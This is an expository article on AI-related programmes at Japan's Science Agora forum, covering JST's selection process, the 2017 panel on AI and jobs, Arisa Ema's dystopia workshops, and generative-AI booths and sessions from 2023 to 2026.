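# AI and Society Dialogues at Japan's Science Agora

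## How Science Agora works and how an AI programme gets into it

Science Agora is a free forum on science and society that the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) has held every year since 2006, mostly in Tokyo's waterfront district of Odaiba. *Agora* is the ancient Greek word for a public square. Research institutes, companies, school clubs and citizens' groups run booths, talks and workshops at the forum, usually over a weekend, and anyone may walk in. JST calls each of these a programme, whatever its size. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of many subjects, alongside space, medicine and disaster prevention, and has no track of its own. People who want to discuss AI ethics fill in the same form as everyone else who wants to run a programme.

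### JST, RISTEX and the purpose of the forum

JST is a national research funder under Japan's science ministry. JST (2025) divides its work into funding, think-tank studies, communication between science and society, and support for the research environment. Science Agora belongs with the communication work, but the Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX), which is mainly a funder, now runs it.

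*社会と共に進める知の創出と活用* (2025), RISTEX's brochure, traces the institute's origins to the Budapest Declaration of 1999, in which a world conference on science added serving society to the traditional aims of research. A predecessor started work in 2001, and RISTEX took its present name and form in 2005. It funds projects in which natural scientists, social scientists and people with first-hand knowledge of a problem work together on subjects such as ageing and loneliness. Since 2016 it has also funded research on the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) of information technology.

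JST sums up the forum's purpose as "co-creation", which JST's *サイエンスアゴラについて* ("About Science Agora") uses to mean dialogue whose results feed into policy, problem-solving or new knowledge. JST wants to attract five groups and has different hopes for each. It wants policymakers to work out future policy with the other groups and win trust by explaining what they do. It hopes scientists will find support and new research directions outside their own field. It wants businesspeople, a group in which it includes non-profit organisations, to hear and answer doubts about their business. It hopes the media will find stories and members of the public will get scientists' opinions on their own activities.

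This gives the public a modest role. JST's *サイエンスアゴラ 2018 募集要項* (2018), that year's call for programmes, had gone further by inviting visitors to tell researchers what they hoped for from future science and technology. An AI ethics session fits the 2018 wording better, since most people who attend one have no AI project to seek advice on.

The English text of JST's *Science Agora 2024* lists five conditions for everything at the forum. An activity must be with society and for society, related to science, self-motivated, devoted to dialogue with a diverse range of people, and devoted to public dialogue. These conditions exclude closed meetings of specialists but allow almost any open discussion of AI.

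### From public understanding to co-creation

Japan's government sets science policy in five-year Basic Plans. JST's *Science & society policies, initiatives and contributions to science for global well-being* (2020), a set of slides, gives a keyword for each plan's approach to the public: public understanding from 1996, "interactive" from 2001, dialogue from 2006, participation from 2011 and co-creation from 2016. Over these plans, the public's intended role changed from learning what experts explain to helping shape the result.

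The slides come from JST's Department for Promotion of "Science in Society", which ran Science Agora in 2020 and was separate from RISTEX. RISTEX took over the dialogue work in 2023, and JST's *サイエンスアゴラ2023出展企画 募集要項* (2023), a call dated 31 May, already names it as the responsible unit. The AI dialogues before 2023 therefore took place under a different office, although RISTEX took part in some of those forums. In 2021, for example, one of its research areas put on a programme in which secondary-school pupils started from a manga and discussed better ways to use social media.

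JST divides the forum's history into three phases in its 2026 call for programmes, *「サイエンスアゴラ2026」出展企画 募集要項* (2026). From 2006 to 2009 the forum was a square where science met society and science communicators from all over Japan gathered to argue about their work. From 2010 to 2013 it grew into a network and a kind of trade fair for science communication, and JST wanted exhibitors to go from "telling" to "making". Since 2014 JST has presented it as a place open to everybody, where people already active in science and society look for allies. In 2022 JST added co-creation and *sōgōchi*, a policy term for knowledge that combines the natural sciences with the humanities and social sciences.

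The two chronologies do not quite match. The department dates co-creation's entry into the Basic Plans to 2016, and it became the forum's stated position six years later. JST wrote both accounts afterwards, and they describe official intentions. Practice has changed more slowly. When members of the selection committee toured the 2025 forum, they still found some booths where staff did little more than hand out pamphlets, and others with posters made for academic conferences.

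### An AI ethics session in the 2026 selection

Suppose two medical researchers and a patients' association want a public discussion at Science Agora on whether hospitals must tell patients when an AI has read their scans. JST published its call on 9 April 2026, opened applications on 15 April, held an online briefing the next day and closed applications at noon on 14 May. In its written answers from the briefing, *サイエンスアゴラ 2026 募集説明会 Q&A* (2026), JST confirmed that several organisations may apply jointly and that individuals may also apply.

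The group had to choose between two formats.

| | Booth | Session in an open space |
|---|---|---|
| Time | All day, both days | One slot of 60 or 90 minutes, including discussion |
| Places planned | About 100 | About 30, or 15 a day |
| Space | 3 m by 3 m | About 10 m by 4 m |
| Basic equipment | One table, two chairs, one power outlet | 30 chairs (36 on the first floor), a screen, two microphones |
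| Charge | First unit free, second 20,000 yen | Free |
| Staffing | At least one person able to explain, at all times | Speakers and staff named in the application |

Exhibitors pay their own travel and office costs, and extra equipment is expensive. JST listed a projector and screen at 165,000 yen. A session is the natural choice for an argument about medical AI, because people need time to hear a case and answer it. However, a single session with thirty chairs reaches only thirty people, while staff at a booth can talk with visitors for two days.

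Most of the application is short written answers. The group had 500 Japanese characters to say what it wanted to gain from talking with visitors and what it could offer them, and 300 each for its audience, its originality and its approach to dialogue. It also had to write a public blurb of at most 100 characters. JST's model blurb is about AI and invites teenagers to think about disaster prevention with AI, try a simulation and learn about the latest technology that protects their lives. The only question it raises about the technology is how it works. An applicant who copied the model closely would end up with a demonstration, so our group would have needed a blurb that included a disagreement.

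If the group also wanted to use visitors' opinions as research data, it had to explain this to the visitors and get their consent. If its institutions required ethical review, JST expected the group to get approval before applying.

The steering committee then judged the proposals on six criteria:

1. Clear purpose: how the programme connects with society, what the exhibitor wants from the dialogue and what visitors get.
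2. Design for an audience: content that suits a chosen group, or that adapts to different levels of knowledge.
3. Challenge and originality: an idea that surprises or moves people and, from past exhibitors, something new.
4. Two-way dialogue: devices that draw visitors in, such as an opening question or a board for sticky notes.
5. Publicity: a concrete plan for bringing in the intended audience.
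6. Structure: sensible timing and materials for a session, visual appeal and hands-on elements for a booth.

Under JST's fourth criterion, the committee also rejects programmes that merely present a business or technology to visitors, and those that are only a children's science class with experiments or crafts. This would exclude a company that used its slot to present its AI principles, or a workshop in which children only built a chatbot. Programmes can still involve children or experiments, and JST encouraged entries from secondary-school pupils, but visitors must have a part to play other than listening or following instructions.

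One applicant at the briefing asked what JST meant by "dialogue", since the committee's published comments hardly mentioned it. JST answered that people from different positions bring questions, learn from one another and think about the future together, and that this requires no special technique. Group work counts if visitors voice doubts or ideas and staff respond. JST also said that exhibitors would not have to measure the dialogue afterwards, for instance by counting sticky notes. The committee bases its decision on a written plan, though its members do walk round the forum.

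Small groups may find the publicity criterion harder to meet than the dialogue one. JST warned that sessions cannot rely on passers-by and asked for evidence of publicity, such as mailing lists and past turnout. Its example was an organiser who had brought in fifty people through science cafés and school clubs. A university with a press office can easily provide such evidence. So can a patients' association with an active membership, though the people it brings may already share its view of AI.

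The committee has nine members, including a JST executive director as chair, academics, a deputy director of the Miraikan science museum, a Fujitsu project leader and a television announcer turned university researcher. Their listed titles suggest that none holds a post in AI ethics or AI policy. JST publishes neither the acceptance rate nor weights for the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI proposals do better or worse than others. JST did publish a complaint from one visitor who thought the 2025 forum focused too much on AI and wanted more on space, farming and weather. It is unknown how far the committee took this into account in 2026.

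JST planned to notify applicants in mid-June. Each successful group then had a week to return a consent form and until early August to publish its own web page about the session. In 2025 the forum's office had made the detailed pages, which JST deletes after about five years. From 2026 the fullest description of a session is on the exhibitor's site, for as long as the exhibitor keeps it there.

The organisers also chose the session's time and floor, though applicants could name dates they could not attend. The committee grouped programmes by their titles and up to three keywords. JST's press release of 15 July, *「サイエンスアゴラ 2026」出展プログラムが決定！* (2026), lists the five resulting genres, none of which is specific to AI. A session on AI in hospitals could have gone under future technology that changes daily life, medicine, or connections with society, and the choice would have somewhat changed its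 audience. Pairs of committee members took charge of the first, third, fourth and fifth floors of the Telecom Center Building, the main venue for 12 and 13 September.

JST uses a few devices to get strangers talking. Exhibitors rate the difficulty of each programme from one to three chilli peppers. In 2026 JST added the Interest Tag, a sticker that visitors wear to show which genre interests them. Visitors could also use blank stickers to name a subject, such as JST's example of "AI", or to say whether they wanted a quick outline or the details. Exhibitors could then adjust how they opened the conversation. The tag shows an interest but not an opinion, so an enthusiast and a worried patient might both have worn "AI". JST also planned a Share Wall on the first floor, where visitors could post sticky notes about what surprised them or what future they want.

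### Who sets the AI agenda

Applicants to the open call choose their own subjects, and JST told them that it places no particular limits on content. The committee shapes the event by choosing the formats, setting the floor plan and promoting certain programmes on the website. JST also stages its own programmes, and its *サイエンスアゴラ 2020（オンライン開催）募集要項* (2020) has a separate section for programmes that JST hosts, develops with partners or invites. JST's *Society 5.0における学びとは* (2018) advertised a panel on whether AI could change learning. A JST department for strategic research organised it, so JST picked the question and the speakers.

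The question put to participants matters as much as the format. JST's *「サイエンスアゴラ２０２３」の出展企画が決定* (2023) announces, among some 150 programmes, a session to deepen understanding of the goals of Moonshot, a large government research programme. The government has already fixed those goals, so discussing them is closer to the public understanding approach of 1996 than to co-creation, even if the discussion is lively.

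RISTEX also has a less direct influence, because it funds research on AI and society as well as running the forum. Its grants have gone to a Kyoto University project on autonomy and AI, another at Kyoto on close relationships between people and robots, and a Hitotsubashi University project on trustworthy generative AI and its regulation. JST (2024) reported that in the 2024 round RISTEX chose four of 21 applications to its programme on trust in digital society, and three full projects and three planning studies from 28 applications to its ELSI programme. RISTEX's *社会技術研究開発事業 2026年度（令和8年度）公募要領* (2026) invited research proposals from 8 April to 3 June, while the forum's own call was open.

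The six criteria don't favour projects that JST or RISTEX already funds, but such projects probably have an advantage. RISTEX encourages its researchers to hold public events, so a funded AI team is likely to have speakers, materials and an audience list ready when the call opens. JST-funded work can also gain prominence at the forum. One of the nine programmes that the committee recommended in 2026 was a booth on plant senses from a project under ERATO, a JST grant scheme. A residents' group worried about facial recognition in its shopping street could apply on the same terms and would pay nothing for its slot, but it would have to find the speakers and fill the thirty chairs by itself.

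## Dialogues on AI ethics and the future of work, 2014 to 2022

In November 2017 a JST department held a panel on AI and jobs at Science Agora, and the discussion is unusually well documented. Other AI programmes from the years before generative AI are harder to trace. JST's yearly counts add up to 1,367 programmes for the nine forums from 2014 to 2022, and it is unclear how many dealt with AI. JST's 2017 annual report describes six keynote sessions at length but gives only titles and organisers for the others.

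There is no known record of a session devoted to AI ethics at any of these forums. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the only surviving record of a session may be its title in a list. In 2017, only one of the 65 session titles mentioned AI. The ethics dialogues with a documented method took place elsewhere, and Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher, was involved in most of them.

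### The 2017 panel on AI and jobs

The 90-minute session took place on Saturday 25 November 2017 in a meeting room on the eighth floor of the Telecom Center Building. Its Japanese title translates as "Living with artificial intelligence: how will human work change?" JST's department for strategic research organised the session, and Kawaguchi, a member of its staff, moderated. JST reported a large audience of all ages but gave no figure.

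There were four panellists, none of whom did a job that they expected AI to change. Kazuto Ataka was chief strategy officer of Yahoo Japan. Takahira Yamaguchi, of Keio University's science and technology faculty, was testing robots that served customers in a café and helped teach in primary schools. Isamu Yamamoto, of Keio's business faculty, used data to study how AI affects the way people work. Dominique Chen, of Waseda University, studied technology and well-being.

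Three of the four thought the public debate was going wrong. Ataka accepted that AI would bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but he thought people should first ask what future they wanted to build with it. Yamaguchi complained that the media treated AI as a general intelligence when developers were building it for particular uses. Yamamoto objected to an Oxford University study that people often cited as proof of coming job losses. He said the study covered the work that AI might replace but not the new work it would create.

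The Oxford study was almost certainly Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). Yamamoto's objection is sound, because a count of jobs that machines could do is not a forecast of unemployment. But it doesn't show that the new jobs will be as numerous as the old ones, or open to the same people. The science writer who covered the session for JST found Yamamoto's argument encouraging, but worried about a widening income gap between people who could use AI and people who could not. In his report, the panel does not discuss that gap.

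Kawaguchi then asked how work would change. Yamaguchi gave the example of a call centre, where AI would at first suggest answers to the operators and make them more efficient. Later it might take the calls itself, and the operators' jobs could disappear. He concluded that anyone arguing about AI and jobs should say which stage they mean. The distinction is useful because an employer can truthfully say that a system helps staff today while planning for it to replace them.

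When Kawaguchi asked whether machines would also take over teaching, Yamaguchi was more cautious. Pupils had been keen on his robot at first but had lost interest as they got used to it. However, researchers could already estimate a pupil's concentration from how often they blinked, and a robot with sensors to do this might one day manage a lesson.

Ataka compared AI to the pocket calculator. He said a country that refused to use calculators would have fallen behind, and that Japan likewise had to adopt AI to stay competitive. This is a reason for a country or a company to adopt AI, but it offers little to Yamaguchi's call-centre operator, who could lose a job because the employer followed Ataka's advice.

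Kawaguchi also asked what abilities people would need, and suggested that "human-ness" would matter more. Ataka agreed and said that AI could not understand meaning, a claim that seems more doubtful now than it did in 2017. He therefore thought people should improve their own understanding through direct experience, much as one learns to sharpen a kitchen knife by doing it rather than from a book.

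Chen turned the discussion from machines to employers at a time when Japan was arguing about "black companies", firms that overwork and mistreat their staff. He observed that people already failed to treat one another as human, and he wanted them to understand human nature better instead of looking for human qualities in machines. One of his own works, a stethoscope wired to a loudspeaker, let people listen to one another's heartbeats, and some users said it had made them feel kinder towards the other person. Of the four, Chen came closest to saying that the harm AI does at work depends on how employers treat people.

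JST's account of the AI panel includes the moderator's questions and the panel's answers but nothing from the audience, so the audience's role is unclear. The record of a keynote session on genome editing the next day, which the Science Council of Japan organised, does include audience questions. The chair opened by asking whether Japan should edit eggs, sperm or embryos to have babies free of disease, and the second half was set aside for the audience. One person asked whether society would blame parents who refused the treatment, and all four speakers replied. The AI panel may also have taken questions, but the surviving account describes experts informing an audience, which is closer to public understanding than to dialogue.

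Ataka, Chen and colleagues (2018) published a 17-page version of the discussion, *Science Agora 2017 talk session*, in a JST journal on information management. According to its abstract, the panel also gave recommendations to young people. The English title, which includes the question "Will AI replace your work?", is blunter than the Japanese one.

### Other AI events linked to the forum

JST also used the Science Agora name for events held elsewhere and at other times of year. On 18 October 2017, 139 visitors came to one such event in an office building in Tokyo's Akihabara district to hear Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo researcher and one of Japan's best-known commentators on AI. A non-profit that promotes links between universities and industry ran the evening with Hayakawa, a publisher of science fiction. Their partnership had begun with a keynote session at Science Agora 2015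 on bringing scientists and fiction writers together.

Matsuo argued that deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, had given machines the equivalent of eyes. Some biologists think that the first animals with eyes set off a burst of new species about 540 million years ago, and he expected a similar burst of new machines, such as robots that could cook with ingredients of uneven shape. He also distinguished intelligence from life, arguing that living things have purposes and that intelligence is only a means of achieving them, so people would still have to choose the goals. This supports Ataka's call to decide on a future first, but leaves open which people should choose.

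On 3 and 4 February 2018, the Fukuoka City Science Museum and a technical college held a Science Agora event on robots. Minoru Asada, an Osaka University roboticist, gave a lecture on the future of society with AI and robots, then talked with four pupils from a local high school in front of about 200 people. One of the pupils' questions was how people and robots should relate to each other. JST recorded that the speakers answered carefully, but did not record their answers. The organisers hoped to attract more young people to robot research, which may have left less room to question whether some robots were a good idea.

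Later in 2018, JST advertised the panel on AI and learning at that year's main forum. So in both years, JST's research managers chose questions about adapting to AI, first at work and then at school.

### HITE and another way to ask about jobs

RISTEX was meanwhile funding research on the same issues through the Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE) programme. JST's *人と情報のエコシステム（HITE）* (2017), a briefing for prospective applicants, explains why the programme existed. AI, robots and connected devices were entering everyday systems, and the government's Basic Plan had named unsolved problems such as who is responsible for what an AI-equipped robot does. The briefing also cites a view that the state and researchers had done too little to explain technology and deal with its ethical, legal and social issues.

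Jiro Kokuryo, a Keio University professor of policy management, headed HITE. In JST's booklet for the programme's third year, he wrote that guidelines for developing technology come to mind first as an answer but are not easy to set, because nobody can fully foresee where a technology will go, society reacts in unexpected ways, and the values behind the rules also change. HITE therefore aimed to develop basic concepts, build a community of researchers across disciplines, and give the people affected a way to respond to one another.

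Kokuryo's key idea was *najimi*, a Japanese word for the way people and things grow used to each other. In a later JST booklet about jobs, he wrote that people in the West tend to ask whether AI will take jobs away, whereas *najimi* leads one to ask how machines change the division of work in a community and the quality of that work. If a care home bought a robot to lift residents out of bed, for example, one would ask what carers, relatives and neighbours would each do now and whether their work would be better, rather than how many carers would lose their jobs.

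His question draws attention to things that a count of jobs misses, but it assumes that people and machines will end up living together well. That makes it more useful to a community deciding how to use a robot than to one deciding whether to have one. A carer who is dismissed also still needs an answer to the first question. Kokuryo did not think harmony would come by itself, and he called for rules on how machines are developed and used, and for better public knowledge of them.

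One of the speakers on the 2017 panel on jobs was close to HITE, though the programme did not organise the panel. JST's *To the Future of People and Information Technology* is a conversation between Chen, Ema and Toru Nishigaki, an emeritus professor of the University of Tokyo, and presents the three as pioneers of the HITE community.

### Arisa Ema and the dystopia workshops

Ema works in science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and society shape each other. In 2014 she co-founded the Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility study group (AIR), according to Tokyo Forum (2019), a conference where she spoke. JST's report on the 2017 forum does not mention her, and no record has been found of her taking part in Science Agora in any other year, though she may have taken part in one whose details JST has deleted.

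AIR's early work brought AI researchers together with scholars from the humanities and social sciences. In *Dialogue Platform and Value Synthesis for AI Ethics and Systems*, Ema reports on a project to build a platform for such conversations. KAKENHI, a general grant scheme for academic research that is separate from RISTEX, funded the project from April 2015 to March 2017. Her team also surveyed different groups about their views of AI and studied how robots change what managers, staff and customers want from a service. The project's *2016 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* concluded that surveys were not enough and that more people had to be able to join the discussion.

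In January 2017 the team tried something more unusual. Ema, Nagakura and colleagues, in *Practice of creating a community to discuss Artificial Intelligence and society*, a 2017 conference paper, describe how they asked people to imagine a dystopia, which they defined as a society that most people would not want. They expected that sorting through these fears would reveal, by contrast, the society that people did want. The method had five steps:

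1. The organisers invited people from very different fields. Fifteen came to the first workshop and 27 to the second, among them AI researchers, philosophers, lawyers, medical researchers, novelists and playwrights. The youngest were undergraduates.
2. At the first workshop, on 9 January, they explained the aim, and the group discussed the imaginary world and how to run the project.
3. At the second, on 14 January, each participant brought a real or possible case that could become the theme of a dystopia.
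4. Afterwards the organisers grouped the results by what had caused things to go wrong.
5. They planned to turn the material into stories set about five years ahead and, over a year, to write a research report explaining the technology and society in them.

The organisers had expected stories about accidents or crimes that engineers and officials had failed to foresee. As the discussion went on, participants were more disturbed by stories in which everybody means well and the result is terrible. They also noticed that information technology was already producing such situations.

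Ema and colleagues identified three causes. One is a bad fit with existing institutions. Daily home health monitoring is meant to keep patients well, but the extra data could overwhelm doctors and damage the health service. Another is a design that improves the overall result while leaving some people worse off. A system for reducing traffic jams might do this by steering drivers without their noticing. The third is that people want different things, so a service that one user finds convenient can feel like an invasion of privacy to another.

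The paper arrives at questions about the nature of responsibility, work, democracy and free will. It does not describe the society that participants wanted, so readers have to infer it from the participants' fears. Still, asking what would make a well-meant system unbearable has a clear advantage over holding a panel on job losses, because it gets people to say what they value instead of arguing about a forecast. The paper also criticised Frey and Osborne's study, months before Yamamoto made a related complaint. It argued that the study's estimates were based on what was technically possible and left out the economy and regulation, and so encouraged the belief that technology alone decides what happens.

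Ema and colleagues also learned that experts are afraid of talking to one another. An idea that seems normal in one field can cause outrage in another, and researchers who fear a public backlash keep quiet. Ema and colleagues wanted a place where specialists could safely provoke such a reaction and learn from it, and they recommended art and humour to get people talking. These workshops were for specialists, students and writers, however, and a public forum would have needed a different set-up.

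### The public dialogue of September 2017

Ema soon helped with a public dialogue that the Japanese Society for Science and Technology Studies held in September 2017 for about 60 people, including student facilitators (Ema, 2018, *AI and Society*). AI researchers, humanities scholars, a lawyer, a journalist, and a Go player gave short introductions. The participants then discussed medicine, education, emotional robots, law, and technology with both civilian and military uses. The organisers wanted people to start from their own view of AI and to share the values behind it.

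They used three methods to make this easier. Participants mapped their feelings with emojis and short comments. An illustrator turned the conversation into pictures, a technique called graphic facilitation. A "value awareness system" helped people notice what mattered to them. Ema reports that participants discovered how differently they imagined and even defined AI. This result is modest but necessary, because people can't usefully argue about whether to trust AI if they have different machines in mind.

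*Governing AI in Society* (Ema, 2018), a five-page research note in the society's journal, reports on a "participatory dialogue event on AI and robotics". This is probably the same event, given the author, subject and publisher. The event was not part of Science Agora, which took place two months later and did not list it. Ema has continued this kind of work at her university. Tokyo College's *グローバル AI ダイアローグ* (2024) describes an August 2024 workshop there, at which about 60 people discussed generative AI, facial recognition and the use of AI in child-abuse cases.

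### Who is responsible, and who decides

The 2017 panel said little about responsibility, but Ema and colleagues wrote that when an automated system assists a doctor or a driver and someone is hurt, the blame could fall on the manufacturer, the user, the machine or its surroundings, and that the law had not caught up. Professor Shishido, a legal scholar, discussed a similar problem in a University of Tokyo course on AI and society that Ema helped to teach, which is recorded in *Lecture Report*. Shishido told the class that existing precedents might seem to cover a self-driving car whose brakes or software failed, but if the software had needed an update, responsibility might lie with the seller, the manufacturer, the software provider or the individual user.

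Kokuryo's idea of *najimi* makes it harder to assign liability. He rejected the choice between leaving every decision to humans and handing decisions over to machines, and imagined people and machines acting together as a new kind of agent. That may describe a doctor working with a diagnostic system quite well, but it isn't obvious whom a patient should sue if that combined agent harms them.

Yuko Harayama, a member of the government's top council on science policy, made the broadest claim at Science Agora about who should decide how AI is used. At the 2017 opening ceremony, she called for a debate across society about what to approve, use and restrict. She did not say how such a debate would lead to a decision.

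Ema's course tried out a method in which groups of four or five students sorted everyday tasks by whether they wanted a machine to do them and whether a machine could do them within ten years. When students disagreed about a task, they divided it into smaller ones instead of arguing about who was right. For example, students who disagreed about cooking might agree to cook themselves and leave the washing-up to a machine.

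The students placed most tasks among those they wanted to hand over to machines and expected machines to manage within ten years. They disagreed more about brushing teeth, and an engineering student was surprised that several classmates cared about doing it themselves. Takeyo Todo, a doctoral student, noticed that the students had disagreed little about far weightier matters, such as elections and toilet assistance for people who need care. Todo put this down to their similar education and experience. The people who would receive that care did not take part in the sorting, and they might have disagreed.

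## Programmes on generative AI and living with AI, 2023 to 2026

Generative AI spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 but was slow to reach Science Agora. None of the roughly 150 programme titles on JST's list for 2023 mentions it. Seven titles mentioned AI of some kind in 2024, and nine did in 2025. Most of these programmes were booths where visitors tried something out, and only a few asked them to debate the technology.

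Most of the record is titles and short blurbs that exhibitors wrote before the event. These describe the exhibitors' plans but rarely report what visitors said.

### 2023: copied personalities

The 2023 forum ran online from 26 to 28 October and in person on 18 and 19 November. On the evening of Friday 27 October, a group called Mon☆Parunasu held an online session, recommended by the steering committee, on AI that learns and reproduces a person's character and way of speaking. The group asked how people should accept and use such a system, and whether the law should regulate it. Online sessions had a 60-minute main part followed by 30 minutes in which viewers could join in, but there is no known account of the answers to the group's questions.

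The question suits people with no technical training, because everyone has a personality that somebody might copy. It also needs to distinguish people who agree to be copied, such as a man who wants a copy to answer his e-mail, from people who may not have been asked, such as an employee whose employer copies her before she leaves.

JST also ran a contest on the social network X for signs that a future society would need. One of the three themes was the future of AI and IT. Entrants wrote about 100 characters on the pattern "once this is normal, we will need a sign for that", and a designer was to turn the winning ideas into signs. JST's example was a landing place for flying cars. On the AI theme, someone might have proposed a sign for telephone lines that a machine answers, which would require deciding what people have a right to know about a machine.

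Two booths focused less on argument. The team that makes the science radio programme Rikei no Mori invited visitors to improvise a play with the humanoid robot Pepper and try to change the story's ending. The South African embassy had a booth called "SA×AI", with a title about happiness through what looks like the Zulu word for "thank you". It is unclear whether "AI" there meant artificial intelligence, since *ai* is also Japanese for "love".

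### 2024: pictures, critics and a card game

At the 2024 Science Agora, held on 26 and 27 October, seven of the 153 programmes had AI in their Japanese titles. The English list has six, because the translation of one title, about rising seas, omits the word. None of the 40 sessions had AI in its title, so visitors encountered the subject almost entirely at booths.

The best-documented booth was Rikkyo University's. JST's *Report on Science Agora 2024* describes a Rikkyo display of AI-generated images without naming it, but the programme lists show that it was a booth run by the university's science communication office, SCOLA. The booth was called "DALL-E MUSEUM" in English and, roughly, "Dalí's 'eye' museum" in Japanese. The English title suggests that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E made the pictures, though neither list confirms this.

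Visitors interpreted the pictures freely and talked about futures that science might bring. They could then draw their own. The blurb opened with the question of whether food from a 3D printer could ever become the taste of home. JST reported that the display captivated many visitors and made them think about the future of science and technology.

Pictures are a good way to start such a conversation because there are no wrong answers and a child can begin as easily as a professor. However, the opening question was about cooking. The subtitle gave the topic as "the future of AI and me", but it is unknown how often participants got as far as discussing AI.

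Two other booths were about living with AI. An exhibitor called Technoxia, there only on the Saturday, presented a society shared with AI robots and a future with "Non", presumably a robot. JST's list doesn't describe what visitors did there. The Japanese Association for the Advancement of Science (JAAS) asked visitors how people should coexist with AI, wording that, like Kokuryo's *najimi*, assumes the machines' arrival. It also asked about researchers' careers and how to evaluate research. The committee recommended the JAAS and Rikkyo booths.

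The remaining booths treated AI as something to play with or to make things with:

- Nagoya University's Arita-Suzuki laboratory had visitors draw a picture, which an AI critic then praised or mocked.
- EGCs, a team of university students, brought a card game intended to make people like science. The students had developed it in conversation with a generative AI, so visitors could play without using any AI themselves.
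- Araya Visionary Lab, with a partner called PGV, let visitors draw with generative AI and play the card game Old Maid with a device that measures brain waves.
- The Water City project showed a map of Tokyo in the year 2300, after the sea has risen, which it had imagined with AI.

AI also featured in programmes whose titles do not mention it. In one session, deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing people practised together for a disaster, using an app that identifies alarm sounds by AI. The session's stated purpose was to raise awareness of evacuation, but it is a better starting point for discussing trust in AI than most of the booths, because an error by the app could be fatal.

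On its visitor flyer, JST grouped "robots, AI, programming" as one interest, separate from health, careers and the United Nations' development goals. Visitors who came for the social side of AI had no obvious label to follow.

### The AI Booth Rally

The seventh AI title in 2024 was the AI Booth Rally, a service to help visitors find their way around the forum. An AI consortium at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a large public research body, ran it with RISTEX. The name recalls the stamp rally, a Japanese pastime in which people go from place to place collecting stamps.

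Visitors scanned a booth's QR code with a smartphone, and the AI recommended which booth to visit next. They could scan the code there to get another recommendation. Before the event, JST had said that the AI would learn and suggest programmes to suit each person, and that the aim was to get people moving around the building.

JST wrote afterwards that the rally had attracted particular attention and made visitors more satisfied, and that it could be useful at events unrelated to science. It also thought the rally and the committee's floor plan had together probably helped people use their time well. The report gives no figures for how many people scanned a code or followed a recommendation, and no comparison with visitors who did not use the rally, so the claim about satisfaction is the organiser's impression of its own service.

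The committee arranges the floors so that people come across things they did not expect. An AI that learns a visitor's taste could do the opposite and send a child who scanned two robot booths to a third. Whether the rally's AI did this depends on what AIST designed it to do, which the report does not explain. JST presented the rally purely as a guide, but it could also have prompted a discussion about whether visitors minded letting a machine choose for them.

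AIST and RISTEX brought the service back in 2025 as the AI Booth Navigator. Visitors again scanned codes at the booths, and JST now promised information about the exhibits as well as recommendations.

### 2025: AI versions of the dead

The programme for 25 and 26 October 2025 has 129 entries, of which nine (about 7%) have AI in the title. This is a modest share, although one visitor complained of too much AI.

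Much of the growth came from regular exhibitors. Four of the nine programmes were new editions of AI programmes from the year before, and another three came from groups that had exhibited in 2023 without AI in their programme titles. In 2023, for instance, STEM Leaders held a session in which students planned their lives ten years ahead. In its 2025 session, participants learned about generative AI, used it to design their future selves, and then discussed social problems. Technoxia, by contrast, moved away from AI and returned with a booth about where household electricity comes from.

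The Nagoya laboratory expanded its single AI critic into a panel of critics with different personalities. It also showed groups of AIs producing words and stories that changed over time, and invited visitors to explore the creativity of an "AI society". Water City asked people to write what they imagined on an interactive map, next to realistic satellite pictures of a flooded Tokyo made with generative AI. Such pictures make a distant change easier to imagine, but staff would have needed to explain that the pictures were not forecasts. EGCs' card game still had AI in its title but not in its description. A new booth, run by a research project on engineering large molecules, let visitors try designing a drug with the protein AI associated with the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

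JST's press release *「サイエンスアゴラ 2025」130 を超える出展プログラムが決定！* (2025) lists twelve programmes that the committee recommended. One was an AI advice bureau by the Rikei no Mori team, where visitors typed in a worry and an AI replied in the style of a famous novelist such as Osamu Dazai or Yukio Mishima.

On the Sunday at four o'clock, a project on "AI of the dead" held an hour-long session titled "Would you want to bring back someone dear to you with AI?" The organisers promised a thorough debate on the ethics and law of AI that lets people talk with the dead, and on how society should deal with it. The session addressed AI ethics more directly than any other in the lists from 2023 to 2025, but the committee did not recommend it.

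Most people in Japan would probably not have wanted to interact with an AI recreation of a dead person. *How Far is Digital Recreation of the Deceased Acceptable?*, a conference paper, cites Japanese studies from 2021 to 2023 in which between 1.3% and 6.6% of respondents were willing to do so, but adds that generative AI may since have changed people's minds. Even if demand is low, somebody has to decide whose wish counts when one daughter wants to hear her father's voice again and the other is horrified, and the father may have left no instructions.

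Earlier that Sunday, an association of genetic counsellors, who help patients understand inherited conditions, ran a 90-minute session on genomes and AI. Participants imagined a near future in which an app called GENO-AI links people's genes with their health habits, and considered how they would choose to look after their health with help from the app and a human counsellor. The question in the session's title was whether people could still choose for themselves. This is more specific than whether they trust AI, because a person may accept that an app is right about a risk and still not want to hear about it.

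Four more programmes mentioned AI only in their descriptions. In one, AIST researchers took questions for an hour about how AI might affect science and society, and about information security. Another, a booth on computer chemistry, included the possibilities and problems of AI among its discussion topics.

### 2026: an ideathon with AI

On Sunday 13 September 2026, from 10:30 to 12:00, Science Agora included an ideathon, a workshop in which groups develop ideas within a time limit. Its title translates roughly as "Everyone's co-creation ideathon, woven with AI". A group that works for an inclusive society, starting from the experience of the people affected, organised it. The committee recommended this session and two others that year.

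JST's press release gives the title, time and organiser but no description, so the best guide to what the group intended is its previous session, in October 2025. People who use wheelchairs, have impaired sight or live with an illness talked about their lives, and then everyone discussed an inclusive future and held an ideathon. The 2026 title presents AI as the means of weaving ideas together, so participants probably used it to develop or combine suggestions about inclusion, and may have spent little time discussing AI itself.

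There is no known account of what the ideathon produced, and a detailed one may never appear because JST does not ask exhibitors to measure their dialogue. A useful account would compare the participants' own words with what the AI produced from them. If a blind participant complained about a particular station crossing and the AI turned this into a general call for accessible transport, the group would have lost the detail that an official could act on.

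Little is known about other AI programmes in 2026. JST said in its press release that visitors would be able to learn about robots, brain technology and AI through demonstrations, and that pupils and students would run card games, debates and workshops. The release names only the nine recommended programmes, one of which, the ideathon, has AI in its title. This sample is too small and selective to show whether AI's share of the forum rose again.

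### Debate, demonstration or tool

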